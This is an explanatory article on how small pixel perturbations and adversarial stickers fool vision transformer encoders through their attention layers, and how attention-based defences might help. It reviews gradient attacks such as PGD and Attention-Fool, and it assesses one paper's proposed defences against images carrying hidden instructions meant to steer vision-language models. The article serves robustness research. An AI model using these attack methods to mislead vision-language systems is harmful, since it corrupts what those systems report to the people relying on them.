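# Making vision encoders less sensitive to small image changes by modifying their attention layers

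## Vision encoders, small perturbations and the three proposed changes

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, lists of numbers that a classifier or a language model can use. Most current encoders are transformers, networks whose layers use attention to mix information between parts of the input. Attention is a weighted average whose weights the network computes separately for each image. Like older image networks, these encoders are vulnerable to carefully chosen changes to pixel values that are too small to notice. Such changes can alter the vectors so much that the classifier names the wrong object or the language model describes a scene that is not there.

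The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. A smaller body of work changes the attention layers instead. Some proposals penalise attention to odd-looking regions or replace the weighted average with one that resists outliers. Others pool the results of parallel attention computations or add noise to them. How much protection these changes still give once an attacker knows about them is much less clear than it is for adversarial training.

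### From pixels to a vector

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. For example, its encoder can cut a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 × 14 = 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values. A learned matrix maps those values to a vector of fixed length D (also 768 in the "Base" model), and the encoder adds a second learned vector that marks the square's position. The result is a patch token. An extra token, the class token, represents no square and goes in front of the patch tokens, so 197 tokens enter the first layer.

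Each layer then does two things. The second is the less interesting one for present purposes: a small network processes every token separately. The first is attention. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for the pair. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in token i's row and divides them by their sum, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1. These are the attention weights, and token i's update is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

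Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the reason for the division by √d. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Long vectors therefore produce large scores, and large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls.

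A layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The Base model has 12 heads per layer, each working with vectors of length 768/12 = 64. The layer joins the 12 outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix. This is equivalent to giving every head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so an ordinary transformer already does some pooling across heads, with learned coefficients. The Base model's 12 layers of 12 heads produce 144 attention maps per image, each a table of 197 × 197 weights. The Large model has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 maps.

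Attention is the only step in the encoder's layers at which tokens exchange information. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers, so the content of one corner can reach every other token early on. People who want to contain the effect of a bad pixel therefore look at attention first.

After the last layer, the encoder produces one vector for the whole image. The original design uses the final state of the class token, while other encoders average the patch tokens. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a benchmark of encoders for spotting faked faces, had to handle both conventions. Language models usually need more than a single summary vector. In the scientific model that *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes, a small network called the projector maps the visual tokens into the space of the language model's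 word vectors, and the language model processes them together with the text.

### One encoder behind many systems

Training a good encoder is expensive, and its vectors are useful for many tasks, so developers reuse existing encoders. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs so that an image and a matching text have similar vectors. CLIP can classify an image with no further training by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog", one for each candidate class, and picking the closest. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two openly available vision-language models built on different language models, use the same CLIP encoder. The developers of both models froze the encoder and trained only the parts around it (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024, *Robust CLIP*).

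This practice continues. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) presented a family of encoders for classification, image search and vision-language models. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 vision-language models from 70 encoders and three language models to find out which encoders work well. Their premise is that the encoder determines what visual information the language model receives.

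A fault in the encoder therefore affects everything that relies on its output. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA by changing each pixel value in its input images by at most 2/255. Its average score over two captioning and two question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 2.25. They then swapped in a CLIP encoder that they had hardened by a form of adversarial training and left the rest of LLaVA unchanged. With this encoder, the average was 71.1 on clean images and 33.2 under attack. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of swap, also without retuning the full model.

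That result also constrains changes to attention in a deployed encoder. The language model has learned to work with the old vectors, so a change that substantially alters the vectors of unattacked images will hurt every downstream system or force its owner to retrain the connecting parts.

### Four ways to change an image

The word "robust" covers resistance to quite different things, and a defence against one may do nothing for another.

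A dense perturbation changes the whole image slightly, moving each pixel value by at most the perturbation budget ε. Images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 lets a value of 100 become anything from 96 to 104. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with the number of values even when ε stays fixed. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so moving each by a single step of 1/255 shifts the sum by about 590m. Changing 590 values with average-sized weights from zero to full brightness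 would have roughly the same effect.

In a patch attack, by contrast, the attacker replaces one region of the image with arbitrary content, for example by placing a printed sticker in the camera's view. (Here "patch" means the replaced region, not one of the squares into which the encoder divides the image.) A 32 by 32 pixel sticker that lines up with the grid completely corrupts 4 of the 196 patch tokens and leaves the other 192 intact until attention starts to mix them. A defence that searches for outliers can look for those 4 tokens, whereas a dense perturbation shifts every token slightly and may produce no outliers.

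Blur, sensor noise and compression damage are common corruptions. Nobody chooses them to make a particular model fail, which matters more than their size. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that random noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so its effects cancel on average, while an attacker chooses changes whose effects add up. Good accuracy on noisy photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, accordingly treats bounded perturbations and common corruptions as separate tasks.

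Unlike the others, hidden data may not be designed with any model in mind. Steganography, the concealment of a message in an ordinary file, can store text in an image by overwriting the last binary digit of many pixel values. A program written for the scheme can read the digits back. A vision encoder contains no such program; it multiplies pixel values by learned matrices. Hidden data can affect the encoder only if it survives the image's preprocessing. Many encoders accept only one input size, often 224 pixels across. Shrinking an image from 1,792 pixels across to 224 by averaging merges 64 original pixels into each new one, so changes of a single step up or down largely cancel out. Pathade (2025) notes in *Invisible Injections* that compression is just as destructive to these changes.

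Whatever survives of the hidden message must then shift the encoder's internal vectors, or features, in a consistent direction. The digits of an encoded message look much like noise, and the cancellation that makes noise harmless in a linear model applies to them too. In practice, a hidden message moves the features reliably only if somebody has fitted it to the encoder. For the defender, such a message is a dense perturbation, regardless of its content.

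Resizing filters out less than it used to. The encoder of *Intern-S1-Pro* takes images at their native resolution, and Tschannen and colleagues trained variants that support several resolutions and keep the original aspect ratio. Preprocessing also doesn't stop perturbations that an attacker has fitted to the model. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) smoothed and JPEG-compressed attacked versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They found that this hardly helped plain vision transformers, although it did help hybrids with convolutional parts.

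### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as the percentage of test points for which the attack finds no adversarial example. An attack can fail even when a harmful perturbation exists, so any robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

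An undefended encoder is far less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists results for CLIP under a ten-step attack at 1/255, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. Accuracy drops from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds, from 83.9% to 0.7% on dishes of food, and from 52.0% to zero on car models. CLIP keeps the most accuracy on Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, where it drops from 85.7% to 14.7%.

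Three attacks recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, takes one step. It computes how the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the worst possible perturbation for a linear model, but only a rough guess at the worst one for a deep network, because the gradient may change a short distance from the original image.

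Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step it clips any pixel value outside the budget back to the limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better by other means. That was somewhat optimistic as a guide to evaluation, because someone must choose PGD's step size, and PGD fails when the gradient disappears. Croce and Hein showed the second problem on a published defence whose output scores were so large that nearly every entry of the gradient came out as zero. When they divided the scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, the apparent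 robustness shrank. This is gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradients but leaves the harmful perturbations in place.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a fixed bundle of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, uses gradients in a different way. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran the bundle on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack is still the usual test. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy models lose when they are made robust, uses it on 30 ImageNet models at 4/255 and 98 models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures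 in ten classes. Croce and Hein meant AutoAttack to be the minimum test for any new defence. A defence that changes the attention computation also needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is designed to target that change.

### Pathade's three measures

Pathade's paper deals with images that contain hidden instructions meant to steer a vision-language model. Among other defences, it briefly suggests "attention mechanism hardening", which consists of three changes to the vision encoder. The first penalises attention to statistically unusual image regions. The second, which Pathade calls robust attention pooling, averages across attention heads so that no single head becomes a point of failure. The third adds noise to attention during training.

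The paper describes all three changes in one sentence and leaves nearly every design decision open. Pathade does not define "statistically unusual", which could mean unusual compared with the rest of the image, the training data or the encoder's own features. The pooling could average the attention maps before they are applied to the values, or average the heads' outputs afterwards, which is a different operation. Pathade also does not specify the noise's distribution, its strength or where in the network it is added. Anyone building this defence would have to choose among several related methods, some of which other researchers have worked out in detail and tested.

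Pathade describes implementing the measures but reports no separate results for any of them. The paper gives no clean accuracy, no success rate for the attack against an encoder that has them, and no comparison with an encoder that lacks them. Its ablation experiments, which remove or vary one component at a time, concern the attack. The 67.8% mitigation at 96.4% of the original performance, reported a few lines later, is for an ensemble that sends the image through several independent pathways.

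Pathade reports a combined mitigation of 73.4% and a loss of 1.4% on standard benchmarks for a pipeline of four defences placed around a model whose attention layers are unchanged, so neither figure measures the effect of modifying attention. The pipeline preprocesses the image (which reduces attacks by 23.7% on its own), analyses its statistics (18.9%), runs a neural detector (32.1%) and monitors the model's output (28.4%). The 73.4% comes from a formula. If the four defences were independent, they would together stop 69.9% of attacks. The formula as printed multiplies the share that gets through by an "interaction factor" of 0.85, which gives about 74.4%, not 73.4%. The factor also makes the defences more effective together than they would be if independent, although the paper describes their interaction as subadditive. Applying it to the mitigated share instead would give 59.4%.

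## How a small change in pixels redirects attention

A changed pixel first alters the token for the image patch that contains it. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from that token. Changes to the query and key alter the attention scores and therefore the attention weights, while a change to the value alters what the layer averages.

Write aⱼ for the weight that some token gives to patch j, and vⱼ for that patch's value. The token's update is Σ aⱼvⱼ. If a perturbation changes the weights by Δaⱼ and the values by Δvⱼ, the update changes by

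Σ aⱼΔvⱼ + Σ Δaⱼvⱼ + Σ ΔaⱼΔvⱼ

The value route is the sum of the old weights times the changes in the values, and the weight route is the sum of the changes in the weights times the old values. The last sum multiplies two changes, so it is negligible when both are small. Since the weights add up to 1 before and after the attack, the Δaⱼ add up to zero, and the weight route has no effect if all the values are equal. Redirected attention therefore does harm only when the patches that gain weight hold different content from those that lose it, which an attacker who controls a patch's pixels can arrange.

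### One patch among 196

The value route is a plain weighted sum: double the change in the values and the change in the update doubles too. The weight route passes through the softmax, which behaves quite differently. Suppose a token scores 196 patches (leaving the class token aside), and 195 of them score exactly 0. If the remaining patch scores s, its weight is

a = eˢ / (eˢ + 195)

| Score of the patch | Share of attention | Gain if the score rises by 1 |
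|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 43% | 24 points |
| 8 | 94% | 4 points |

The same increase in a score changes the attention weight very little when the weight is near 0 or 1, and much more when it is in between. If the components of a query and a key have variance 1 and each vector has 64 of them, both vectors have a length of about 8. The layer divides their dot product by √64 = 8, so the key must move about 5 units in the query's direction to raise the score by 5. That is a large move for a vector of length 8, though trained encoders can greatly amplify small changes.

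A dense perturbation, which can alter every token, can also redirect attention to one patch by lowering the scores of the others. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all 196 changes nothing, but raising one score by 0.5 and lowering the others by 0.5 has the same effect as raising the one by 1. For a patch with a starting score of 5, this increases its share of the attention from 43% to 67%.

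### No global limit, but a local one

A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that dot-product attention has no such bound that holds for all inputs.

The simplest case of their proof uses tokens that are single numbers. The score of two tokens is their product, and each token is its own value. If token i is 0, all the scores in its row are 0, so its weights are uniform and its update is the mean of all the tokens. If it then moves slightly above 0, large positive tokens gain weight and large negative ones lose it, so the update increases at a rate of 1/N plus the variance of the N tokens. If half the other tokens are at +10 and half at −10, the update moves about 100 times as far as the token did. At ±100, the factor is about 10,000.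 The tokens can be any distance apart, so no constant bounds this factor for every input. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that attention is the only standard layer without such a bound. This is an obstacle for certified networks, which need a known constant.

Pixel values are bounded, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded range, but Kim and colleagues point out that this constant depends on the range. They also propose a variant that scores each pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, using one shared matrix to produce both. This variant has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, which grows no faster than √N log N, where N is the number of tokens.

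For an ordinary trained encoder, the useful quantity is the local Lipschitz constant, which holds only near a given image. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) compares the published bounds. One grows with N(N+1), which is 38,612 for 196 patches. A tighter one, from *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023), grows with √N. When Castin et al. measured the local constant in two language models, it grew only with the fourth root of N. Both bounds depend on the size of the weight matrices and the tokens, but not on which tokens receive the attention.

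Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, put the attention weights into the bound. Let X hold the tokens, P be the attention map with rows pᵢ, and A be the product of the query and key matrices, W_Q W_Kᵀ/√d. The norm ‖·‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For one head, the matrix J of all derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs satisfies

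‖J‖ ≤ ‖W_V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · maxᵢ ‖M(pᵢ)‖ ), with M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Each term corresponds to one route. The head's output is P X W_V. In the value route, P stays fixed while X changes, so the output changes by at most ‖P‖‖W_V‖ per unit change in X. In the weight route, P changes while the X it multiplies stays fixed. The scores XAXᵀ contain X twice, so they change by at most 2‖X‖‖A‖ per unit change in X. The matrix M(pᵢ) converts a change in row i's scores into a change in its weights. Multiplying by the fixed X and W_V contributes another factor of ‖X‖ and a factor of ‖W_V‖.

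Yudin and colleagues proved that ‖M(p)‖ is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the largest and second-largest weights in the row. In the 196-patch example, ‖M(p)‖ equals this bound, which is 0.005 at a score of 0, 0.247 at 5 and 0.058 at 8. The bound can never exceed 0.5, which it reaches when two patches each hold half the attention. The weight route is therefore most sensitive when a few patches share most of the attention, and least sensitive when attention is uniform or concentrated on one patch.

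Settled attention can, however, amplify changes that pass through the values. If every token spreads its attention evenly, ‖P‖ is 1. If all 196 tokens attend only to the same patch, ‖P‖ is √196 = 14, because any change in that patch's value passes in full into all 196 tokens' updates.

On ImageNet photographs, the new bound was tighter than earlier bounds in every layer and head of the Large vision transformer. Like any local bound, it applies only to very small changes to an image. In the example, the slope is tiny at a score of 0, yet at a score of 8 the patch has 94% of the attention. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) addresses these larger changes, proving that the greatest possible difference between two attention maps shrinks as the lowest entropy the layer can reach goes up (entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread). This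 favours even attention over settled attention. Methods that counter token overfocusing or smooth the softmax with a temperature also aim for even attention.

Yudin and colleagues used their bound to build a training penalty, JaSMin, which considerably reduced the local constant of the whole network but made it only slightly harder to attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy under a four-step PGD attack at 2/255 rose from 27.5% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.05% to 88.83%. Under AutoAttack with the same perturbation limit, accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. On Imagenette, an easier set of larger photographs, the best setting raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.9% to 12.0%. Some of the gain against PGD may be gradient masking, because pushing the softmax towards its flat regions weakens the gradients that PGD follows.

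### Attacking the scores directly

The flat start of the softmax curve is a problem for attackers too. PGD follows the local slope, which for a patch with 0.5% of the attention is almost unrelated to how much the attack could gain higher up the curve. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) splits the gradient of each attention layer into the part that flows through the attention weights and the part that flows through the values. On a natural image, the weight part was typically about 20 times smaller than the value part. An ordinary PGD attack therefore works through the values, as if the attention weights were nearly constant.

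The Attention-Fool attack adds a term to the usual loss that measures the average score between all the queries and the attacked patch's key. The scores have no flat region before the softmax, so the gradient doesn't vanish. The attack combines the heads and layers with a smooth version of the maximum, which favours redirecting a few heads completely over shifting all of them slightly. One version targets only the class token's query, because the classifier makes its prediction from that token. *Patch-Fool* (2022), developed at the same time, maximises the attention weights after the softmax, so its gradients are small again.

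Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, where it filled exactly one of the encoder's squares. They attacked ResNet50, a convolutional network, and two families of vision transformers: the original ViT and DeiT, which was designed to need less training data. The attacks in the table below ran for 250 steps with momentum, which carries part of the direction of earlier steps into each new one. The last column shows results for the version of the attack aimed at the class token.

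| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, usual loss | Robust accuracy, attention term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT Base | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT Base, 384-pixel input | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT Tiny | 69.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT Base | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT Base, 384-pixel input | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | no attention layers |

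The attention term matters most for ViT Base at 384 pixels, where the patch covers 0.17% of the image. The gap between the usual loss and the combined loss is larger without momentum. On ViT Base at the standard resolution, the usual loss then leaves 13.5% accuracy and the combined loss leaves 2.6%. Patch-Fool's loss leaves 17.5%, and a random search that uses no gradients leaves 49.8%, so testing only by random search would make the encoder seem fairly robust. The comparison with ResNet50 is less solid, because a patch in the centre might hurt a convolutional network more than one in the corner.

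In many heads, the queries form one cluster and the keys form another some distance away. An attacker who pushes a single key towards the query cluster makes it the best match for almost every query. Lovisotto and colleagues reproduced this with random tokens and found that a smaller push was enough when the query and key matrices were larger, the vectors were longer, or the tokens' average was further from zero. Training moves real encoders in this direction. In the first layer, the largest stretch factor of W_Q W_Kᵀ, the product that also sets ‖A‖ in the local bound, is 0.8 before training, 61 in trained ViT Base and 175 in trained DeiT Base. However, this factor alone is a poor predictor of robustness, since DeiT Base has the larger factor but resists the attack better.

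The clearest evidence for the weight route comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. On 100 photographs, the version with the deeper convolutional network had an average precision, a standard score that accounts for both missed and false detections, of 54.4. A 64 by 64 pixel patch optimised with the usual loss lowered the score to 31.8. Lovisotto and colleagues then optimised the patch only to maximise attention to one token in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's output. This lowered the score to 2.1, even though they excluded detections that mostly overlapped the patch. But with a shallower convolutional network and a 48-pixel patch, maximising attention alone did no better than the usual loss.

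Patches also attract attention when they are not optimised to do so. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Qin ran ordinary patch attacks on DeiT and found that part of the attention moved to the patch, although most of it stayed on the object. In a ResNet, the corresponding maps of influential pixels hardly changed.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

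If misdirected attention is the trouble, cancelling the noise in the attention map looks like an obvious cure. Differential attention attempts this. Each head computes two attention maps from separate queries and keys, subtracts one from the other and applies the result to a shared set of values:

output = (A₁ − λA₂)V

Differential attention subtracts one attention map, scaled by a factor λ, from another, which should largely cancel the noise they share. The factor λ usually starts at 0.8 and changes during training. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) showed that the subtraction can also make the layer more sensitive to attacks.

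Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two maps with respect to a perturbation, and let θ be the angle between them. The gradient of the difference has squared length

‖g₁ − λg₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + λ²‖g₂‖² − 2λ‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ cos θ

With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, if both maps respond to the perturbation in the same way, cos θ is 1 and the noise cancellation leaves a combined gradient only 0.2 times as long as g₁. If they respond in opposite ways, cos θ is −1 and the factor is 1.8. If their responses are unrelated, cos θ is 0 and the factor is 1.28. The subtraction lengthens the gradient whenever cos θ is below 0.4, so this can happen even when the gradients don't oppose each other.

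Takahashi and colleagues argue that the subtraction encourages opposed gradients during training anyway. To sharpen the focus on an object, A₁ must rise where A₂ falls, and such maps tend to react to a perturbation in opposite directions. They don't prove this, but their measurements support it. The gradients were mostly opposed in single-layer models trained on small images. Opposed gradients also occurred throughout DiffCLIP, a version of CLIP with differential attention, most often in its first layer.

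With a single layer, the differential model was easier to attack than the standard one in every comparison, for both dense perturbations and patches. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, PGD changed the differential model's predicted class for 41% of images when λ started at 0.5, 85% at 0.8 and 42% at 0.95. The formula predicts a steady increase with λ when gradients are opposed, so it does not explain the drop at 0.95. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that a very large λ cancels too much.

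Depth changes the picture as well. On Tiny ImageNet, models with four attention layers gave these success rates:

| Attack | Differential attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 0.5/255 | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Dense, 1/255 | 28.2% | 23.1% |
| Dense, 2/255 | 38.7% | 38.6% |
| Dense, 4/255 | 63.2% | 64.9% |
| Patch, 4 pixels wide | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| Patch, 8 pixels wide | 64.7% | 61.4% |

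On CIFAR-10, stacking more layers made the differential model more robust than the standard one against attacks of size 1/255, while at 4/255 attacks on both models succeeded most of the time. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the reversal at 1/255 to noise cancellation that builds up from layer to layer. Their bound for D layers is (αL)ᴰ, where L is the sensitivity of a differential layer and α is the share of the disturbance that survives the subtraction. For standard attention, the bound is the standard layer's sensitivity raised to the power D. If these factors are the same at every depth, the model with the larger base has the larger bound at every depth, so the theory as stated does not explain the measured reversal.

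Among pretrained models, DiffCLIP was more vulnerable than standard CLIP on COCO photographs at every budget and patch size, but the differences were slight on ImageNet. So the added fragility is clearest in shallow models under small perturbations.

### Dense perturbations and patches

A sticker attack depends on the attention weights much more than a dense perturbation does. Suppose a dense perturbation shifts the value of every patch by the same vector δ. Because the weights in a row add up to 1, the value route then shifts the update by exactly δ, whatever the weights are. A sticker that shifts the value of one patch by Δ contributes only aΔ, where a is the attention weight on that patch. In the 196-patch example, this is 0.5% of Δ at a score of 0 and 94% at a score of 8. Real dense perturbations don't shift every value identically, but an attacker can choose pixel changes whose effects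 point the same way.

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) built dense attacks that ignore the weight route by holding one vision transformer's attention weights constant while computing gradients. At a budget of 16/255, the resulting images fooled other models 42.5% of the time, compared with 29.9% when the gradients also ran through the weights. Values are evidently enough for a strong dense attack. The experiment does not completely isolate the value route, because the finished images still change the attention weights of any model that processes them. Testing on other models also favors perturbations that do not depend on one model's attention patterns.

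Much of the damage grows outside attention. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) traced which neurons respond most to adversarial images. Few neurons in the first three layers responded strongly. The effect then spread earlier and more strongly in the small networks that process each token separately than in the attention blocks.

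Dense perturbations can still work through attention when an attacker targets it. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, optimised perturbations at 2/255 only to change the last layer's attention map. These caused misclassification in 83.5% to 86.4% of cases across three vision transformers, compared with 96.5% to 98.1% for perturbations aimed at the encoder's output vectors. For captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, disrupting attention did more harm than targeting the output vectors. Those tasks depend on where things are in the picture, so tests on classification alone may understate how much changes in attention weights matter to a language model that receives all the patch tokens.

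## Penalising or removing attention to statistically unusual regions

A sticker does the most harm when the encoder gives it a lot of attention. An encoder that had learned to give odd-looking regions little attention would be less affected by whatever an attacker put there. This is presumably why Pathade proposes penalising attention to statistically unusual regions. Pathade gives no formula, so the version below is a reconstruction.

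### The penalty as a training loss

Every patch j needs an anomaly score sⱼ, near zero for ordinary patches and large for odd ones. Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention weight that token i gives to patch j, and N the number of tokens. The simplest penalised loss is then

L = L_task + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼsⱼ

with the last term averaged over all heads and layers. The factor λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task. The weights in each row add up to 1, so the inner sum is the average anomaly score of whatever token i attends to.

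Suppose an image has four patches with anomaly scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3, and every token gives them weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The penalty is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.32. With weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, it would be 0.48. If λ is 0.1, this shift in attention lowers the penalty's contribution to the loss by 0.084. A classifier's task loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct class, so training favours the shift even if p drops from 90% to 83%. The shift is desirable if the fourth patch is a sticker, but not if it is the only patch that contains the object.

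The penalty also pulls much harder on some patches than on others. Its derivative with respect to the attention score of the pair i, j (the number that goes into the softmax) is proportional to

Aᵢⱼ(sⱼ − s̄ᵢ)

where s̄ᵢ is the row's average anomaly score. Take the earlier example of 196 patches, and give one patch an anomaly score of 1 and the others 0. The pull is 0.005 when the odd patch has 0.5% of the attention and 0.245 when it has 43%. A patch that gets little attention thus contributes almost nothing to training, and on ordinary images this may be the usual case. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* reports that self-attention effectively ignores naturally corrupted patches, unlike adversarial ones. To give the penalty something to correct, a developer would have to include attacked images. That is already a form of adversarial training, so only a control run without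 the penalty could show whether the penalty adds anything.

The penalty may not influence attention when perturbations are dense. If a perturbation gives every patch the same unusualness score s, the inner sum is s for any set of weights, so redistributing attention cannot lower it. If sⱼ depends on the encoder's own tokens, training can also lower the penalty by changing those tokens so that unusual patches score lower, without moving any attention. Treating sⱼ as a constant when computing gradients prevents this.

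As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that trained an encoder with such a penalty and then attacked it. In the closest training method, from *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) fine-tuned two pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, with a penalty on the long tail of the attention that patches give to the class token. So an attention penalty can be added to a pretrained encoder without ruining it. But their penalty doesn't use an anomaly score, and they wanted better features for tasks such as segmentation, not resistance to attacks. *PatchGuard* (2025), a system for detecting defects in images, does combine adversarial training with a loss on attention, but that loss spreads attention out regardless of which patches are unusual.

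### What counts as unusual

The anomaly scores that take the least computation use pixel statistics, such as how much a square's contrast differs from that of its surroundings. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) tested a detector based on locally normalised contrast as one of its baselines. The detector's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. On CIFAR-10 the AUC was 0.976 against PGD, but against the patch attacks Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool it stayed between 0.53 and 0.57 on every dataset. The detector gives each image a single score, which four odd squares among 196 may barely change, so scoring each square separately could work better.

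Even the result for dense perturbations may overstate performance, because Sun and colleagues enlarged small pictures to 224 pixels across. This makes clean images unusually smooth, so added noise stands out. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose originals are twice as wide as CIFAR-10's, the AUC against PGD was only 0.786, although the perturbation budget was twice as large.

The alternative is to measure how far a token lies from the tokens of clean training images. With their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, a standard choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance

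sⱼ = (xⱼ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (xⱼ − μ)

For a single number, sⱼ is the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. For a token with 768 independent, normally distributed components, clean values of sⱼ average 768 with a standard deviation of about 39. A dense perturbation that shifts every component by a tenth of a standard deviation raises that average by only 7.7, which is too little to notice in any one patch. The mean of sⱼ over 196 independent patches has a standard deviation of 2.8, so the same shift becomes noticeable. A detector can therefore average over the image, but a penalty can't because it has to tell patches apart.

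### Text, small objects and the encoder's own outliers

A road sign can take up as little of a photograph as an attacker's sticker, and both can have sharp edges and strong colours that stand out from their surroundings. The anomaly score can't distinguish the sign from an attack. The same is true of small print, a distant bird or the one dark spot on a medical scan. Only the task loss can separate these from an attack, and only when the training labels depend on them. An encoder trained to match images with short captions may seldom need small print, so the penalty could remove it with little increase in the task loss. A language model that later used the encoder to answer questions about a receipt would then lack the text it needed.

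False alarms also add up across patches. A threshold that flags 1% of clean patches flags about two in every clean image of 196.

Some of the most unusual tokens come from ordinary-looking patches. Large encoders tend to turn a few patches of plain background into very long tokens that hold information about the whole image. Ma and colleagues studied these "rogue tokens" in the Large version of DINOv2 on 100 photographs. Near the end of the network, their average length was 523, against 57 for patches showing an object and 54 for ordinary background. They received 29% of the class token's attention. A score based on distance would therefore flag them first, and the penalty would interfere with how the encoder stores information.

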